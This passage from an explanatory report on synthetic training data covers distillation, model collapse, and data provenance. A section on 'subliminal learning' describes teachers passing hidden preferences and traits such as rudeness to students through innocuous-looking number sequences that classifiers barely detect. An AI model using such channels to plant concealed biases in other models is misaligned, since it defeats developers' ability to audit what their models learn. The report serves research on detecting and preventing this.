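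*WorkFactory* (Dai, 2026) applies trial runs to a much wider range of work. The method starts from something a professional might want done, then plans what information the task needs and where the agent will find it. A trial run then shows whether anything is missing or inconsistent. For instance, a request to reconcile two accounts would be impossible if the files contained only one. The system then repairs the task without changing its purpose.

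This produced 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations. Training a 35B Qwen model on a teacher's attempts at them raised its rating on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work, from 879 to 1,565. Much of that increase presumably comes from the teacher's skill, but in separate comparisons, planning and repair reduced the number of faulty tasks and improved the trained models.

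## Why a real source helps

Adding documents improved the student in the SynthQuestions and SPICE ablations, but neither experiment shows why. One possible explanation, from information theory, is that a document can contain facts the generator never learned. This can't be the whole explanation, because students also improve after training on text that contains nothing new to the model that wrote it.

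### What a document can add

Mutual information, written $I(W;Y)$, measures how much seeing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $W$, on average and in bits. Let $W$ be the facts of the world, $G$ the weights of a trained generator, and $Y$ the dataset it writes from a generic prompt. The dataset depends on the world only through the weights, because the random numbers used in sampling have nothing to do with the world. The data processing inequality then gives

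$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;G)$$

Processing data can lose information about the original source but can't add any, no matter how many examples it produces.

Putting a document $D$ in the prompt raises the limit. The conditional mutual information $I(W;D \mid G)$ is the amount that the document reveals about the world to someone who already knows everything in the generator's weights. The inequality becomes

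$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;G) + I(W;D \mid G)$$

Suppose a reliable page reports whether a town council approved a new bridge. If the generator's knowledge leaves both outcomes equally likely, the page adds one bit of information. If the generator has good reason to be 90% sure of the outcome, the page adds about 0.47 bits on average, and if it has memorized the result, the page adds nothing. A famous encyclopedia article may therefore add much less information than a local news story from last week.

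The generator also has to use what the page provides. OSS-Instruct takes only an idea from a fragment of code, so most of the fragment's information never reaches the student model.

### Learning without new facts

The first inequality compares a dataset with the teacher that generated it, but developers want to improve the student, which may have learned less than the teacher. If the teacher has learned that dabigatran is a direct thrombin inhibitor, it can pass this fact on to a student that hasn't, without retrieving any sources. In the notation above, $I(W;Y \mid S)$ can be positive for a student with weights $S$ even when the teacher learns nothing from its own text. This is ordinary distillation, and it can continue until the student has learned whatever the teacher can convey.

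A model can also improve by training on its own filtered answers. Suppose it answers a question correctly in six of ten attempts and makes different mistakes in the other four. The most common answer is right, and training on that answer can make the model give it on the first attempt. R-Zero's first round improved its solver in roughly this way.

An outside checker adds information, but a pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit, and the checker can't make up for poor questions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write new questions over five rounds, while GPT-5 mini checked and standardized the answers. After each round, they retrained the original model on all the data so far, including a human-written starting set.

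The chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 43.5 on four reasoning benchmarks before training and 44.6 after training on the human data alone. Adding questions written with Self-Instruct lowered the average to 43.9, while adding questions from KITE, the researchers' own method, raised it to 45.2. The same pattern held for all five models they tested, with KITE 0.7 to 1.0 points above human data alone.

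KITE looks for skills the model lacks, has the model write questions that need those skills, and keeps questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately. It uses no documents beyond the starting set. Both methods used the same checker, so KITE's advantage came from the questions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 mini's role makes this partly distillation, not purely a model learning from itself.

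Reasoning is a third way for a model to improve without new facts. A model may know every premise of a proof and still be unable to state the theorem immediately. If it works out the proof and trains on the result, it can use the theorem directly next time.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory doesn't account for this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already determine every good opening. But AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and games against itself, ended up with megabytes of useful information in its weights. The researchers propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts the structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data and leaves out randomness it can't predict.

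They tested the idea on cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of on-or-off cells. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models learned one update rule quickly because its patterns were simple, and made no progress on a second because they could find no pattern in its output. On a third rule, they kept improving as training continued. All three programs were about equally short and used the same amount of computation, but only the third gave the models much to learn.

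Finzi and colleagues recommend generating data with processes that are easy to run forward and hard to reverse. For example, a program can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003, then generate a problem that requires factoring the product, 2,021,027. The program already has the answer, but the solver has to find the factors. Some of Absolute Zero's coding tasks use the same asymmetry.

The arrangement of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either with the moves first or with the final board first. Putting the board first made the text harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from it. Rewriting a document as questions might help for a similar reason, even when the questions add no new information.

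The information argument is strongest for facts that the generator can't work out from what it already knows, such as how the town council voted. This fits the earlier comparison in which R-Zero nearly matched SPICE in mathematics but not in general reasoning.

### The reverse-bottleneck analysis

Gan and Liu (2025), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, call data generation a "reverse bottleneck" because the generator adds material from its own training to a short prompt. The name refers to the older information bottleneck theory, in which a neural network compresses its input and keeps what it needs to produce the output.

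The analysis assumes that real examples determine the prompt, the prompt and the generator determine the output, and curation then changes the output slightly. It also treats the output $M(p)$ as the sum of a prompt term, $h(e_p)$, and a model term, $g(e_M)$. This sum makes the mathematics manageable, but it is a large simplification, because a prompt's effect on the output depends on what the model has learned.

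Gan and Liu define the information gain as

$$\Delta I = H(M(p)) - I(h(e_p); M(p))$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable something is. The gain is therefore the part of the output's unpredictability that the prompt doesn't explain. A generator that wrote random digits would have a high gain. FineInstructions would probably have a low one, because it copies most of each answer from a document in the prompt, even though that document may contain facts the generator never learned. So this definition doesn't favor grounding. It measures what comes from the generator, whereas $I(W;D \mid G)$ measures what comes from the document.

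The main result limits the gap between the student's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic training data. With some constants collected into $K$, it is

$$\text{gap} \le C\,[d(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_M) + d(\mathcal{D}_M, \mathcal{D}_{gen})] + K\sqrt{\frac{-\Delta I + B + H(e_M) + \delta}{n}}$$

The first bracket is the sum of two distances, one from the real task to the generator's usual output and one from that output to the finished dataset. In the second term, $n$ is the number of examples, $B$ is how much the student's weights retain about the two parts of the output, and $\delta$ covers the effects of prompting and curation. The derivation also assumes a bounded loss and a network in which every layer discards some information.

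Gan and Liu conclude that a larger information gain, $\Delta I$, improves generalization. However, $H(e_M)$, the unpredictability of the model's own contribution, enters the bound with the opposite sign. Once the prompt's part of the output is fixed, only the model's part can vary, so for discrete text $\Delta I$ can't exceed $H(e_M)$. Extra variety from the generator raises $H(e_M)$, and any resulting increase in $\Delta I$ can at best cancel that rise. A small generalization gap also doesn't guarantee a good student, since a model can do equally badly on the real task and on its training data.

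A second bound limits how large an advantage synthetic data can have over the real examples used to prompt the generator, but it does not guarantee any advantage.

The paper first tests the theory in a simulation where the true data comes from several clusters of points. The real sample covers only some of these clusters, while the generator covers all of them plus some irrelevant ones. Synthetic data became more useful as the number of relevant clusters missing from the real sample grew, and less useful as the number of irrelevant clusters grew. The result is plausible, but the generator has the missing clusters by design, like a teacher model that already has the knowledge its student needs.

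In the second test, Gan and Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on examples written by GPT-4o. Each prompt to GPT-4o included 3, 10 or 20 real examples from Dolly, an instruction dataset. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to other Dolly questions from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the average ratings to scores that add up to 1.

| GPT-2's training data | Converted score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.141 |
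| Synthetic, 3 real examples per prompt | 0.186 |
| Synthetic, 10 real examples per prompt | 0.197 |
| Synthetic, 20 real examples per prompt | 0.202 |
| Real Dolly data | 0.275 |

If the conversion used the plain averages, the best synthetic data raised the rating by only about 0.36 points out of 10, and real data raised it by about 0.67. Going from 3 to 20 examples added less than 0.1 points.

Gan and Liu couldn't measure information gain directly, so they estimated how strongly the synthetic data depended on the real training set. The estimate fell by about 0.3% as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20, which they interpret as a larger information gain. Such a small change is weak support for the theory. Every prompt included real examples, so the experiment can't show what happens without them.

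### How models lose rare facts

Under the data processing inequality, a dataset can preserve all the information in its generator, but sampling usually loses some of it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. In early model collapse, models lose rare material. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

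Errors come from three sources. A finite sample can miss parts of the data, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. The first alone is enough to cause collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in 1% of a model's outputs, and the next model trains on 100 of them and copies the frequencies in that data. The chance that none of the 100 contains the fact is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and in that case the fact is permanently lost. If two contain it, its frequency doubles to 2%. After a second round of 100 samples, the overall chance that the fact has disappeared is about 53%.

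A larger dataset of 10,000 samples would almost certainly include this fact, but a fact with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would have the same 37% chance of being left out.

Averages can hide this loss. Across many repetitions of the example, the fact's average frequency stays at 1%, because the runs in which it becomes more common balance those in which it vanishes. Eventually, the fact is missing from 99% of runs and is the only thing left in the other 1%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse within a single sequence of models, since developers can't average over many expensive training runs.

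Documents can prevent this kind of sampling loss. If one of 100 documents contains the fact and a developer uses each document in one prompt, the fact is certain to reach the generator. The generator may still leave it out of the question and answer.

Shumailov and colleagues tested for model collapse by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They split the text into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The next generation trained on these continuations. When later generations trained on none of the original data, they still learned part of the task but performed worse on real text. Performance degraded only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original data.

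The first model trained on generated text continued a passage about medieval church towers by mentioning a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Every continuation in the training data had started from a real passage, so real prompts alone did not prevent the decline. Searching for highly probable continuations when producing the text probably made the loss of variety worse.

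### Adding to real data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. Error on held-out stories rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

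They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy data. Let $E$ be the error of the first model, trained only on real data. After $n$ rounds, replacement gives an error of $nE$, while accumulation gives

$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E$$

At the end of round $i$, that round's new data makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its noise contribution to the squared error is scaled by $1/i^2$. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation.

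Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried replacing the old data with larger and larger synthetic datasets. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the original data evidently did not come only from having more data.

In the regression model, accumulation limits the damage from synthetic data but never makes a later model better than the first. The result therefore suggests that synthetic data can be fairly safe, but not that it is useful. Accumulation worked less well for images of faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

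GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so in this report's terms the original dataset was itself synthetic. The experiment shows that it helps to keep a fixed dataset from outside the loop, and that dataset apparently doesn't have to be human-written.

### How far collapse applies in practice

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the accumulation result. It shows that if even 1% of a dataset is synthetic, making the dataset larger can eventually stop helping. Its definition of "synthetic" covers any data that follows a different pattern from the real data, so badly matched human data would have the same effect.

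In their regression model, the error that remains with unlimited data is roughly proportional to the square of the synthetic share. With 1% synthetic data, the remaining error is about one ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data. More data at the same mix can't remove this error, but it may be far too small to matter. The result is also consistent with a fixed ceiling on error over many rounds, because error can stay below a ceiling without falling to zero.

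Much of the dispute comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The original paper called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues treated the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation paper, and colleagues argue that the most severe predictions of collapse depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data after each round. In a simple model, the number of rounds before total collapse grows with the size of the dataset and the variety of the original data. For web-scale pretraining, total collapse could take trillions of successive models. They still expect some rare material to disappear, but are unsure how much or how quickly.

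Their reassurance concerns pretraining, and post-training datasets are much smaller. However, many post-training datasets are generated in only one round by a fixed teacher. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can avoid collapse while training only on synthetic data if the data comes from a stable source. Collapse is more relevant to self-play, where a model repeatedly trains on its own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still treats collapse as inevitable when such a loop includes no real data.

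Lambert associates the practical failures mainly with repetitive, unfiltered output from a single model. In that view, filtering, removing duplicates, using several teachers and mixing in human data largely avoid the problem. This seems right for severe collapse, but an overall average can hide smaller losses. Luo and colleagues kept their human data and checked every answer, yet found that accumulated synthetic data improved some skills that were already strong in Llama 3 8B, such as money problems, and weakened others, such as algebra.

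### Four explanations for the benefit

Documents might help by supplying new facts, making questions more varied, bringing their difficulty closer to that of real tasks, or covering subjects that the generator would otherwise neglect. Replacing a generic prompt with documents changes all four at once. Separate experiments could distinguish their effects if the generator, the number of examples and the model writing the answers stayed the same.

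| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Write one question from each of 10,000 pages, or 100 from each of 100 pages, with the same mix of topics and difficulty | The 10,000 pages work better |
| Factual accuracy | Change names, dates and numbers in the pages without changing their subjects or style | The student's factual knowledge gets worse |
| Realistic difficulty | Compare questions with and without documents after matching how often the student answers them correctly | The documents' advantage shrinks |
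| Topic coverage | Replace each page with a label for its topic | The labels work nearly as well |

There is fairly good evidence that real sources help by improving topic coverage. Choosing documents on relevant subjects accounted for more than half of SynthQuestions' advantage on GSM8K. Luo and colleagues also removed parts of KITE one at a time, using Llama 3 8B. Without the step that targets weak skills, the average score fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the model's score before training. The generator could evidently write useful questions about those skills without documents, but it had to be told which skills to target.

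Taking only topics from real text may not be enough. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* used the same 7B model to rewrite web pages and to write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines taken from web pages. Models trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as those trained on ordinary web text, but models trained only on the textbook chapters did notably worse.

That result suggests that a page's content matters, not just its subject. But the tests measured how well models predicted existing text, most of which doesn't look like a generated textbook, so style may explain part of the difference. The experiment was also on pretraining, where models have to learn facts and language that models in post-training usually already know.

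The evidence for variety is weaker. KITE uses less likely tokens more often when generating questions, and removing this feature lowered the average by only 0.3 points, which could easily be noise. In the pretraining study, ordinary web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to those of the test text, yet some mixtures with synthetic data worked better. Vocabulary is a crude measure of variety, and neither result comes from comparing many documents with a few.

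To test the effect of difficulty, Luo and colleagues changed which questions KITE kept. Including the easiest questions and excluding the hardest lowered the average score by 0.6 points, and doing the reverse lowered it by 0.5. Moderate difficulty therefore seems to help a little even without documents. SPICE's ablation can't show whether documents help beyond this, because its two versions may have used different difficulty rewards.

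Factual accuracy is the hardest explanation to assess. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of rewritten and direct answers comes close to testing it, but they measured which responses a judge preferred, not whether the responses were true. They also didn't change the facts in a passage while keeping the subject, style and difficulty the same, so their results can't separate the benefit of true information from the other benefits of working from a page.

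## How it matters which model wrote the text

Even when a document supplies the facts in a training example, a model still chooses the words in most pipelines. Whether the task was invented for training is separate from whether a model wrote the text, and changing either one alone can change the student model.

In two experiments described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues varied only the questions, and Xu and colleagues varied only the model that answered Magpie's questions. Each change affected how well the student model performed.

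*Beyond Owls* (2026) compared answers from the ordinary Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with answers from a teacher, a version of the same model that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy. Both models answered the same 11,000 Alpaca instructions, which were unrelated to counting letters. A student trained on the ordinary model's answers stayed at its starting letter-counting accuracy of 26.6%. A student trained on the teacher's answers improved, though it remained far below the teacher. Both datasets had the same invented tasks and answers from the same family of model, so most labels would be the same for both.

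### Human prompts with model-written answers

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) shows the opposite combination, in which people wrote the tasks and a model wrote the text. The prompts came from red-teaming experiments, in which crowdworkers try to bait a model into harmful replies. Lambert considers Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in preference training.

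One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. A model trained only to be helpful recommended an app. When the researchers asked it to identify anything harmful in its reply, it answered that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. They then asked for a rewrite, and the new reply advised against hacking. The training record pairs the original prompt with the rewritten reply and omits the critique. The model can revise a reply several times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a short list.

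After fine-tuning on these records, the new model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better fit a principle. Bai and colleagues used these choices as labels for harmlessness and combined them with human judgments of helpfulness to train a single preference model.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human judgments of harm, but the instructions had changed along with the source of the labels. In the earlier data, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, whereas the people testing the new assistant had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The result therefore doesn't show that models judge harm better than people do.

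"Human-written" can also be too vague a description of the prompts, because a crowdworker told to provoke a model may ask different things from a person who actually wants to get onto a neighbor's network.

### Learning from the teacher's text or the student's own

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model's policy is how it chooses the next token. On-policy data consists of responses from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data comes from another model or an older version of the same one. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is therefore off-policy, while RLVR normally uses on-policy data.

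Distillation can work either way. Its usual measure of the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every possible next token. Let $\pi_T$ be the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Offline distillation has the teacher write each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and minimizes

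$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_T} \sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

On-policy distillation has the student write the response, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The two objectives differ in which model writes the text and in the order of the distributions inside $D$. The offline order is called forward KL, and the on-policy order is called reverse KL. Suppose the teacher starts half its answers with "Yes" and half with "Certainly", while the student starts 99% with "Yes" and 1% with "Certainly". The forward KL is about 1.61 and the reverse KL is about 0.64. Forward KL pushes the student harder to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL mainly penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't.

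If a developer has only the teacher's text and not its probabilities, offline distillation is the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, a common method gives each token the student writes a reward of $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$, the teacher's log probability for that token minus the student's. If the student gave a token a 40% chance and the teacher would have given it 10%, the reward is about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token without training on text the teacher wrote. The method usually requires both models to use the same tokenizer, so developers mostly use it within one family of models.

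The main argument for on-policy data is that mistakes can compound. Suppose a student trained on the teacher's text makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $L$ tokens. After one mistake, it continues a text unlike any it saw in training, and in the worst case it gets every later token wrong too. A mistake at token $t$ can then lead to $L - t$ more, so the total over all positions can reach order $\epsilon L^2$. A student that has practiced on its own mistakes can learn to recover, which limits how many more each one causes and brings the total down to order $\epsilon L$.

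For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a response of 100 tokens, the student makes about 5 mistakes in the worst case, compared with 0.1 if it recovers immediately. At 200 tokens, the figures are about 19 and 0.2.

The bounds come from DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which a teacher labels the situations a learner reaches. Lambert cautions that the bounds are only an analogy for language models. The proof counts each action as either matching the teacher's or not, whereas distillation compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary. A student that writes "large" where the teacher would have written "big" has not made a mistake, and that choice need not cause errors later in the text.

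### The same prompts with different writers

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in many ways besides which model writes the responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that choice. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separately varied which model wrote the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. They trained Llama 3.2 1B students with Llama 3.1 8B teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems.

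The best settings reached an average accuracy of 72% with on-policy data and 73% with off-policy data. The choice of objective mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% whichever model wrote the text and whatever the learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On-policy data also didn't prevent the student from forgetting other skills. Scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

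On-policy data did raise accuracy by 10% to 15% on a harder version of the arithmetic task. But when Piskorz and colleagues continued training with RLVR, the student models that had started with off-policy data had the strongest lasting results.

The teachers' responses in these experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. If the compounding argument is right, the differences should be larger for long responses. In a test on mathematics problems with responses averaging 622 tokens, on-policy data with reverse KL did best at the lower learning rate. This result is consistent with the argument, but it is weak evidence because the test had one run per setting.

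Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, studied larger models and longer responses. For each of 17 teacher–student pairs, they compared ordinary on-policy distillation with a version that sampled one response per prompt from the student before training and reused those responses throughout. Both versions used the same objective and the same mathematics prompts in the same order.

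The reused responses worked better for 14 of the 17 model pairs. When Qwen3 14B learned from a 235B teacher, the reused responses led by 13.1 points at the end of training. The advantage tended to be larger when the two models initially disagreed more about which next tokens were likely. Both versions reached 74.1% for the pair that agreed most closely among those in the study's method comparison.

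The paper also reports a gain of 13.6 points for a smaller student, but the on-policy score in that comparison came from another team's paper and was measured with a longer response limit. In the matched comparison, the gain for the same pair was 9.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that on-policy responses can grow longer and drift into text the teacher would rarely produce, where its feedback is less useful. If so, the compounding argument is incomplete, because it depends on the teacher identifying the best next step from any position the student reaches. Reusing the student's early responses worked less well than ordinary on-policy distillation when the student was a base model, because those responses were too poor.

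For two pairs, the researchers also replaced the student's early responses with the teacher's, and the results were worse. This supports using the student's own text, but the researchers kept the reverse KL objective, which Piskorz and colleagues found works poorly on teacher-written responses. A comparison using forward KL would test the teacher's text more fairly.

Which model writes the training text can also affect habits that accuracy scores don't measure, such as the language a student writes in. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and then distilled it into a student. The student still wrote mostly in English after on-policy distillation, where it writes the training text itself, with reverse KL. The other three combinations of writer and objective made it switch almost completely to Spanish. They suspect that once a response has started in English, even a teacher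 told to reason in Spanish predicts more English.

### Preferences hidden in number sequences

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from training data that is unrelated to those traits and shows no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher told to love owls generated number sequences, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

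van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. For each trait, they followed these steps:

1. They told a teacher that it loved a particular animal or person.
2. The teacher continued sequences of numbers from 0 to 999, adding up to ten numbers each time.
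3. A filter removed anything that was not a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 lists.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, without the instruction about the trait.
5. They asked this student for its favorite animal, actor or politician, and compared it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

In one case, about 78% of a Qwen2.5 7B student's answers named Donald Trump, compared with 0.06% of the control's. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and nearly absent in Ministral 8B. Training Qwen on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made it *less* likely to name those animals. Sequences of chess moves also passed on preferences, but less strongly than numbers.

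A simple classifier trained to distinguish a trait-carrying teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones barely beat chance, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5. A more sophisticated detector might do better, but a person reading the sequences would find nothing objectionable.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) later suggested a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of values that shifts a model's behavior in some direction when added to its internal activations. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector. It slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the student can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also makes it favor cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

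This also explains why the base model matters, since the same vector has different side effects in different models. Training an OLMo model on numbers from a Qwen model therefore doesn't make it favor cats. *Beyond Owls* found a similar limit for letter counting. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the ordinary model's answers.

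The effect may also depend on LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a common training shortcut that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At one rank, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% without it. A Qwen model without this training mentioned them in 8.9%.

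Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. This suggests developers could avoid the effect by not using low-rank methods such as LoRA, but many use LoRA because it needs fewer computing resources. A developer who tests a model with a different system prompt could also miss a preference that returns with the original prompt.

A teacher model can pass on traits without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that preferred a particular animal scored them. The student learned only from those scores. Its preferences moved measurably toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals.

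These shifts were much smaller than those in the experiments with teacher-written numbers. An effect of 0.035 on Kim and Choi's scale changes the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's actual choices barely changed. In further tests, undesirable traits such as rudeness did appear in students' answers. No transfer was detectable when the judge came from the other model family. A student trained on on-policy text can therefore still be influenced by the model that scores that text.

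### What a source check leaves in place

Checking an answer against its source can catch a false claim but not a preference hidden in the choice of words. Accurate summaries of the same article can differ in what they mention first and how they phrase it, and the teacher model makes those choices. Blank and colleagues found that their explanation also held for code and for paraphrases, where an original text determines most of the content. None of these experiments used questions and answers checked against a source, so the size of the risk there is unknown, but such checks aren't designed to remove it.

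Copying most of each answer from the source text, as FineInstructions does, should leave less room for hidden traits because the teacher chooses relatively few of the words. Another precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model, but this makes on-policy distillation harder. That method usually needs the teacher and student to divide text into tokens the same way, and in Zhao and colleagues' results it did best relative to reused responses when the two models already agreed closely. The most convenient teacher is therefore often a model related to the student, which is also the kind most likely to pass on a hidden trait.

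### Getting training data back out of a model

A model's output can also reproduce data it was trained on. Xu and colleagues suspected that Magpie's questions partly came from Llama 3's memory of its post-training data, but Meta hasn't released that data for comparison. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

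They gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn, much as in Magpie, and compared each output with the real training examples. Matching the wording found almost no copies, but comparing meanings with an embedding model found at least ten times as many close matches. In one pair, the arithmetic question and worked solution were the same, but four of the five answer options had different numbers.

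Barbero and colleagues then collected about 930,000 generated examples, cleaned them with Gemini 2.5, and trained the 7B OLMo 2 base model on them. They trained another copy on the original dataset, which has about as many examples. The generated examples were shorter, totaling 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion in the original.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
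| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| IFE (instruction following) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The paper describes the results as comparable except on instruction following, where the researchers suspect that too few of the extracted examples were relevant. The drop on MATH is smaller in points but still almost a fifth of the original score. Some of the gains elsewhere might come from Gemini's part in cleaning the data rather than from the extracted data itself.

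Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, also reproduced some of those problems word for word, even though its training rewarded correct answers, not repetition of the questions. In a separate experiment, training on 57,000 extracted problems recovered most of the benefit of the original training.

Data that a model writes from an almost empty prompt can include close copies of someone else's dataset. If people wrote the originals, a developer could be training on their questions while believing a model had invented them.

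### What a useful record would include

*Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* (Lambert) notes that models now contribute to every stage of post-training, from writing prompts and responses to choosing between answers and checking them. The label "synthetic" could refer to any of these. If a study reports only that synthetic data improved a model, readers can't tell whether to copy its tasks, teacher or judge, or whether the teacher shared a base model with the student. A more useful record would describe each part of an example separately.

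| Part | What to record | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The document, code or question, and which steps used it | A writer may never have seen the page behind a question |
| Task | Who or what wrote it, and for what purpose | Red-teaming prompts differ from ordinary users' questions |
| Response | The model, its version and instructions, and any later rewriting | An instruction to love owls can affect a list of numbers |
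| Label or reward | The person, program or model responsible, and its criteria | A judge can pass on a preference through scores |
| Student | Its base model and how it is related to the writer and judge | Hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same base |

The model version matters even when the student wrote its own responses, because Zhao and colleagues got different results with text from early and current versions of the student. The record should also show whether the same model wrote and judged the responses, since Lambert reports that models tend to rate their own responses higher.

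Developers have most of this information when they generate the data and can easily save it then. Recovering it later can be very hard, as the number sequences show. A record of the SynthQuestions example about thyroid tests would list a medical abstract as the source and the Llama 3 8B chat model as the author of the question. The entry for the answer would be blank, because Zhu and colleagues don't say which model wrote it. One of their student models was also Llama 3 8B, so without that entry no one can tell whether it was trained on answers from a closely related model or an unrelated one.

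## What open post-training pipelines use

Most developers keep their post-training data private. A few publish it along with the recipe, so anyone can see where the tasks came from, which models wrote the answers and what the developers removed. Ai2 has done this for three generations of models. Its largest sources include real users' questions and tasks that a model wrote without a source document. Questions written from documents make up a smaller share.

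### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

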